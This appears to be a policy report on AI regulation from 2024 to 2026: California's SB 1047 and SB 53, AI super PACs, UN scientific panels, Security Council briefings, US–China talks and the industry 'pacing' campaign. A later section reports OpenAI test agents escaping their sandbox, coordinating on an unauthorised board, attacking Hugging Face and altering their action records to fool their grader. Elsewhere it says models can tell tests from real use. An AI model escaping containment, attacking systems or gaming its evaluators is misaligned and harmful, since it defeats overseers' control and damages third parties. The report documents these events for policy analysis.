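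The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, saying the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called it the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible guardrails.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though his stated objections to SB 1047 also apply to it. SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them, adds a revenue test that narrows it further, and takes no more account of high-risk uses than SB 1047 did. Between the two bills, the demands on companies changed, and so did the advice Newsom had received.

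On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The leaders of the working group included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a former California Supreme Court justice, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Critics could reasonably ask whether such a group would recommend strict rules. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured openness over prohibitions but also recommended third-party assessments, which most companies had not asked for.

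Civil society played a much larger part in these bills than in any summit declaration. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that propose and campaign for it. Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills. The other sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement of 2023. The Secure AI Project took its place for SB 53. These groups, rather than the companies, chose to focus both bills on catastrophes and leave discrimination and job losses to other laws, although the safety plans in the bills came from company practice.

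### What SB 53 lost on the way

SB 53 became weaker in some respects between July and September 2025. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it wanted to add yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry would have time to grow. The law does not require these audits.

The July text would also have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the law, they instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another July provision would have required a company to disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could say about it. The law requires companies to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".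 The dropped wording would have helped fill a gap that SaferAI had found in the companies' own frameworks.

The July text counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people in a single incident, and the law made this definition stricter by lowering the number to 50.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry bodies, opposed SB 53 outright in July. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Their pressure probably explains some of the cuts, but Wiener also had his own reasons to make the bill lighter after the governor vetoed his last one. The state Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

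In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this is weak capture at most. The law now requires companies to publish their plans and follow them, which leaves Californians better off than voluntary promises did. The industry's influence shows in the differences between the two bills, and how much harm that influence did depends on whether SB 1047's audits and ban would have worked.

### Do these laws shut out newcomers?

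SB 1047 exempted any company that spent less than $100 million on training a model. A smaller developer could still come under the bill if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) a covered model and used enough computing power, but few start-ups do that.

SB 53's revenue threshold changed in favour of smaller companies. The July text had no threshold, the committee proposed $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million. If compliance cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier hypothetical example, it would take at most 5% of a covered company's revenue at the committee's threshold and 1% at the final one. Such a law seems unlikely to protect OpenAI or Google from a start-up.

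Smaller developers have some duties too. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report when it releases the model, with details such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties cost little to meet, and they partly cover rich start-ups that escape the stricter rules because they have no sales.

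A larger gap is that the full duties depend on a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not face them until 2028, though AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

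### Audits and the bills of 2026

New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In SB 315, Illinois took up the annual audit requirement that had been dropped from SB 53.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on private certification and auditing of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee before doing any audit that a state law requires. The agency would keep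 complaints about an auditor for ten years after its enrolment ended, and could share them with other agencies for enforcement.

Supporting AB 1405 commits a developer to little. The bill regulates those who carry out compulsory audits, but neither it nor SB 53 requires any audit. SB 813 offered companies something in return, and its value would depend on how strict the certifiers were. If developers could choose their certifier, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Still, a register of auditors would make a future audit law easier to pass, because opponents could no longer say that nobody was qualified to do the work.

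### Attempts at federal preemption

The industry also asked the federal government to override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models the same month. OpenAI's 2024 argument looks weaker in light of its proposal, because the federal arrangement that would replace state law was voluntary.

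In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban and proposed a national transparency rule instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress would still have to pass a law to create a lasting national rule.

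Companies reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules would be wasteful. SB 53 itself bars California cities and counties from passing their own rules on the same risks. But California replaced local rules with a state law, whereas the ten-year ban would have removed state laws without replacing them with a federal one.

### Two networks of political committees

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 to campaign for light regulation and a single national rulebook. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among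 the largest donors. The couple gave their own money, so their donations do not show the company's position, though many people treated them as if they did.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the network's donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a linked non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections, but such a gift can free the group's other donations for campaigns.

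| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

The totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The writer Molly White's tracker, which Stan cites, gives a lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Much of the difference probably comes from spending the tracker leaves out, such as money for state races.

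Leading the Future announced larger sums than it reported spending. It said it had $140 million committed. It also claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing for that period showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Other parts of its network could account for some of the difference. Announcing a large sum can frighten politicians even if the group never spends it.

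### What happened in the races

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation. It is unclear whether the network's $8.1 million caused Bores's defeat, since Public First spent almost twice as much, $15 million, supporting him.

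The victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated shortly before the November vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that she lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

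Leading the Future's success rate of about 85% is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates held safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much easy races can inflate a success rate, using figures from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won 91% of their races overall, but they won all 74 in which they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

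Public First's winning candidates included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law. The group may have its strongest claim to have changed a result in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary. Outside money is most likely to matter in a close race, but a close result doesn't prove that it did. The groups that wanted regulation also lost races, including those of several Republicans whom Public First supported, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

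The November results also can't be read as a vote on AI safety. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses such elections, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but much of the campaigning on AI was about data centres, which have little to do with SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

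### Winning seats and winning votes

Helping to elect a candidate does not guarantee a group that candidate's support on legislation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winner of Florida's election for governor. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, wants "federal guardrails".

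Political money could still have effects that election results don't reveal. For example, a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, thinks members of Congress now fear voters much more than the industry's spending. If he is right, the backlash has offset much of the deterrent, but no one has measured either effect.

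The donors also gain access, which is most useful for stopping a law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His network's main goal, a national rulebook that overrides state laws, would normally need 60 votes too. The laws in California and New York stay in force as long as Congress passes nothing.

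## The United Nations and the scientific panels

Governments have to agree on which AI risks are real before they can agree on remedies. In climate policy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science, and governments negotiate over emissions separately. AI now has two similar scientific efforts, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

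### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts contribute to it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate people to its advisory panel.

Bengio and the writers control the text of the International AI Safety Report, which is its main protection against outside pressure. Companies, civil society groups and the governments' nominees can comment on drafts, but none of them can block a finding. The IPCC gives governments more power, since they approve its summaries line by line. Companies still influence the AI report indirectly, because much of the evidence about the newest models comes from tests that their developers ran and chose to publish.

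The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It concluded that safety testing before release had become harder, partly because some models could tell a test from real use. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 after failing to rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. It found no clear effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

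Its list of risks is wider than the one Britain set for Bletchley, including effects on work and on people's ability to make their own decisions, as well as misuse and loss of control. Some of the groups that protested in 2023 had asked for this wider list. But the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel by a resolution in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes 40 members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel is open to employees of AI companies but not to UN staff. Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could conflict with the work. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer.

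The panel must produce a summary report every year. The report, like Bengio's other one, must not prescribe policies. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's first 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour and the United States voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's role.

The two bodies have different strengths. A chair who picks a team of specialists can work fast, while 40 people appointed by almost every government can claim to speak for countries that have no AI laboratory or testing institute. The bodies are not fully independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. If both reach the same conclusion, a sceptical government could fairly question how far the second assessment confirms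 the first.

### The Global Dialogue and the call for red lines

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. The resolution scheduled the 2026 session for July in Geneva, alongside the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, and the 2027 session for New York. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes a series of meetings on AI, including the General Assembly's on 25 September 2025, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke.

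The Global Dialogue's rules let companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in the discussions, but only governments take part in the consultations on shared priorities that are meant to follow. This is more open than the Bletchley summit, where most of the protesting groups had no invitation, though it leaves the wording to states. The Dialogue also can't make binding rules, so a group that influences it can get at most a line in a summary.

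Other campaigners wanted governments to move directly to prohibitions. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples include control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

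A red line resembles the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, except that governments would set it and have to enforce it. The campaigners asked for enforcement as well as agreement, and enforcement is much harder. Governments can probably agree that no AI should launch a nuclear missile, but they would find it far harder to agree on who may inspect military computers to check. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, no government had announced an agreement with the enforcement that the campaigners wanted.

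### Who spoke to the Security Council

The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023 and has returned to the subject several times since. It held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, according to *Aware but Unwired* (2026), by the NYU Center on International Cooperation. France convened the 23 September meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it.

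Four people briefed the members. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists them in their planned speaking order: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share open models. Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, as the expected speakers for the Council's debate on AI a year earlier. In 2026, three of the four briefers ran companies, and none came from a trade union, a rights group or a developing country. This was partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the Council heard from the heads of both companies.

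### What the three executives asked for

Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei wanted an agreed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and shared standards for model tests. He also asked for better ways to evaluate models and verify the results, and for countries to report serious incidents internationally. Delangue argued that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself".

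| Speaker | How the request suits the company | What it could cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | One international standard is cheaper to follow than many national ones | OpenAI would have to report its own failures quickly |
| Amodei | Anthropic advertises its safety record and already tests its models | Outsiders could check that record |
| Delangue | More open models mean more business for Hugging Face | Attackers can use open models too, including against Hugging Face |

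Altman's request for fast reporting is hard to explain as self-interest, because OpenAI had more to report than most. 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website, and that the company told the government only months later, in a message to a general email address. OpenAI had just failed to meet the standard Altman proposed. His secure channels would help officials learn of such incidents but could also keep the incidents from the public, so it matters a lot who has access and what they may publish. Altman's requests were also milder than in 2023, when he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

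Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. A company that believes this would expect its rivals to find common tests harder to pass. That doesn't make the tests a bad idea, and Bengio, who was not selling a model, also wanted binding international rules. Earlier that month, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without Britain's institute testing it first. A common standard might require such a test.

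Of Amodei's proposals, the ban on biological weapons would change the least on its own. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop such weapons, with or without AI, but it has no inspectors. His request for verification matters more, because a new agreement would add something if it made developers test whether their AI can help create these weapons and let somebody check the results.

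Delangue based his argument on the July attack. Mint reports that Hugging Face responded to it with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it is only one case, and attackers would find the same lack of restrictions just as useful. Delangue's request also conflicts with Amodei's. If a common test found that a model could help make a weapon, the obvious response would be to keep its weights private.

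### Bengio on the race between companies

Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept companies' claim to be "trapped in a race". Companies had made this argument for years, and Anthropic had used it to explain why it dropped its promise to pause. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Bengio as saying that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from the companies' own choices. If the speakers kept to the planned order, he spoke before any of the executives.

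Altman did not defend that argument. He said OpenAI did not believe it was "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down on its own before. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. The two leaders' calls for a slower pace had begun a week earlier with an essay by Amodei, and ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models since then. Each company decides for itself how much slowing is necessary, so the releases don't contradict Amodei's promise, but outsiders can't tell whether either company is slowing down enough.

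Bengio's claim is true of each company but does not fully explain the race. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six more months on testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both release early. Each could choose to wait, but neither can get the result it wants alone. They need an agreement that binds both and that somebody checks, which is what Bengio asked governments to provide.

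His account also leaves out the role of governments. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Even if American companies agreed to slow down, their government would still want them to stay ahead.

### The American, Chinese, British and French positions

In the same speech, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made a more careful argument to the Council. He opposed a global regulator and argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand. Instead, he wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

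Kratsios's argument is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that might soon be out of date. It is also a reason to support bodies that try to improve understanding, yet his government had voted against the UN's scientific panel seven months earlier. The argument doesn't apply to everything the executives requested, because a government can ask to be told about an accident before it knows the cause.

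China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. This is consistent with China's domestic policy, which already regulates algorithms and requires labels on AI-generated content. The position was also easy to take, because a global rule had no chance of passing the Security Council against American opposition. The United States and China can each veto any binding resolution there.

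Barrot asked for an international framework to regulate AI. France had previously been less keen on binding rules. It opposed legal duties for foundation models in 2023 and emphasised investment at its own summit in 2025. According to the United Nations, France's delegate in the Council's 2025 debate pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, a voluntary initiative that France started with Canada.

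Britain's emphasis had also changed. In 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience". In 2026 the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, put resilience third, after rigorous testing of frontier models and transparency from their developers. He also warned that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people (*Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026).

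Miliband also said that Britain's institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading labs, an optimistic description given that month's dispute over withheld models. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the day before that fundamental decisions about AI belonged to elected governments. Although Britain still had no law entitling it to "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, his office said it expected this, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*.

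### The American and Chinese talks

While the American government rejected global control, it was negotiating with China about the same risks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. It was the first under Trump, but Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

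Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House that day. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the Americans called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

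An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could clear up the mistake. For this to work, both sides need to know what counts as an incident and what they have to disclose. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House's announcement defined neither and gave no starting date.

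On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed.

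Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would contain or when they would apply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. The article mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

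The most specific result came from Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but is vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets in a few seconds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

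Talking to China is consistent with refusing global rules, because a channel between two governments gives no authority to a third party and either side can stop using it. Other countries are not included in the talks, though an accident could harm any of them. Civil society also had no announced role. Company leaders had at least some access, since Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended the White House dinner for Trump and Xi in September.

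### What companies and governments gain from meeting

An executive who speaks to the Security Council reaches foreign ministers directly while they are still deciding what the problem is. Altman and Amodei both described it mainly as loss of control and misuse, and both proposed standards, tests and incident reports. Their reported requests did not cover how companies obtain training data or who is liable for harm, subjects on which their companies have more to lose. Altman did warn about the concentration of power and said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Saying so carried little risk because the Council can't take those decisions away from the labs, although critics can quote him later if OpenAI opposes a law.

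Governments gain information and a reason to act. Miliband told the Council that the technology's own founders feared what it could do, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". A minister who wants stricter rules can cite such a warning to anyone who calls the risks exaggerated. France gained a prominent meeting, and Britain gained support for the role it wanted as an "honest broker" between larger powers.

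Governments risk letting the companies define both the danger and the remedy, as Britain's next steps illustrate. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis how worried they were and "what governments should be doing", and he planned to speak to Altman next.

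Burnham then proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would keep AI under human control, have developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, let independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. Most of this overlaps with what Altman and Amodei had requested in September, but it also overlaps with what Bengio and many civil society groups wanted, and Britain's institute had briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove that the companies wrote his list.

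The independent checks are the part most likely to test the companies' sincerity, because they would need access that companies are now free to refuse. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort also needs the United States and China to join.

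## The 2026 campaign to slow AI development and the White House Accord

In September 2026, after an accident at OpenAI, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a one-page accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside audits but did not limit the speed of development. The campaign also raised the question of whether competing companies may legally agree to slow down, which earlier negotiations had hardly addressed.

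### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its autonomous AI agents could exploit software flaws. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, they also tried to trick the system that graded them by altering the records of their actions.

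The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. It mattered politically because loss of control, a topic at the 2023 Bletchley summit, had until then been mostly a forecast. Holland & Knight call the attack the first verifiable case in which a major AI company lost control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

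Most of the agents ran on a model the public could not use, so a test shortly before release would have come too late. This helps explain why the September proposals asked for outsiders to work inside the companies during training, whereas the Bletchley agreement had covered only tests before and after deployment.

The government first responded in private. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller labs were unhappy that the government did not publish the result.

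### What the companies asked for

The idea of a joint slowdown predated the attack. In June, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. It ended by calling for slower development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, noted that Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause and that antitrust law might prevent one.

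OpenAI's proposals that summer concerned law rather than the pace of AI development. On 2 June it published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argued that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise needed to govern frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted "reverse federalism", a federal law based on recent and pending state laws. Altman met congressional leaders the week the blueprint was published, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had their own bipartisan draft bill. Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

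Pressure also came from inside the companies. Employees had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and its title became the campaign's slogan. The same week that OpenAI called for national rules, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he had resigned, partly because people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. The second was a worry, which he did not present as a measured forecast, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one in July could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that similar but less severe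 incidents had happened at Anthropic, so every frontier company should act as if the July attack had been its own.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. These embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
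2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under pacing, as Amodei defined it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

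Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own when its safeguards fell behind. The two positions are consistent if, as Anthropic believes, a pause works only when competitors join it. On that view, the second step is the important one, and Anthropic could not take it alone. The first step lets an outsider check whether a company keeps its promises but does not by itself slow anyone down.

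Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker measure, because a company could still use a withheld model to build the next one, which was Amodei's first concern, and because the July attack had mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

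Some critics asked why the public should trust the companies to set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI's risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning this race. The company had just been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that held every company in place would suit the leader best. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

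The charge that he wanted only self-regulation is less convincing. Later in the essay, in a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

### The antitrust exemption

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Three AI companies might agree not to release more capable models for six months so that they have time for safety tests. But their customers would have to keep paying for the old models, and none of the companies would face a better model from the other two. Companies that cared only about profit could sign the same agreement. Holland & Knight therefore warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. The National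 Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing law on joint research, offers only partial protection.

Anthropic asked for an antitrust exemption. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI did not join the request. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the waiver a ruse by "Big AI", which wrongly presents it as a demand of the whole industry.

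Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver depends on what they want to discuss. Antitrust experts told The Indian Express that existing legal doctrines would allow companies to coordinate on preventing a catastrophe. Several cited a past statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a way agents can escape from a sandbox, the warning doesn't restrict anyone's output. A joint limit on the rate of progress is much harder to fit under that statement. Lehane was talking about sharing information, while Amodei's second step also included limiting the rate of progress.

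In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether joint decisions to slow the release of new capabilities were ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Antitrust specialists had not settled the question by then.

Within about a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, and public statements by several executives that slower would be better are weak evidence of one. But the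 suit gives companies a reason to say less in public about what they discuss with each other, which would make any coordination harder for outsiders to check.

### The trade commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. At Georgetown University on 15 September, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded to the idea of a waiver. He said he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. When companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and said everyone should be "deeply suspicious".

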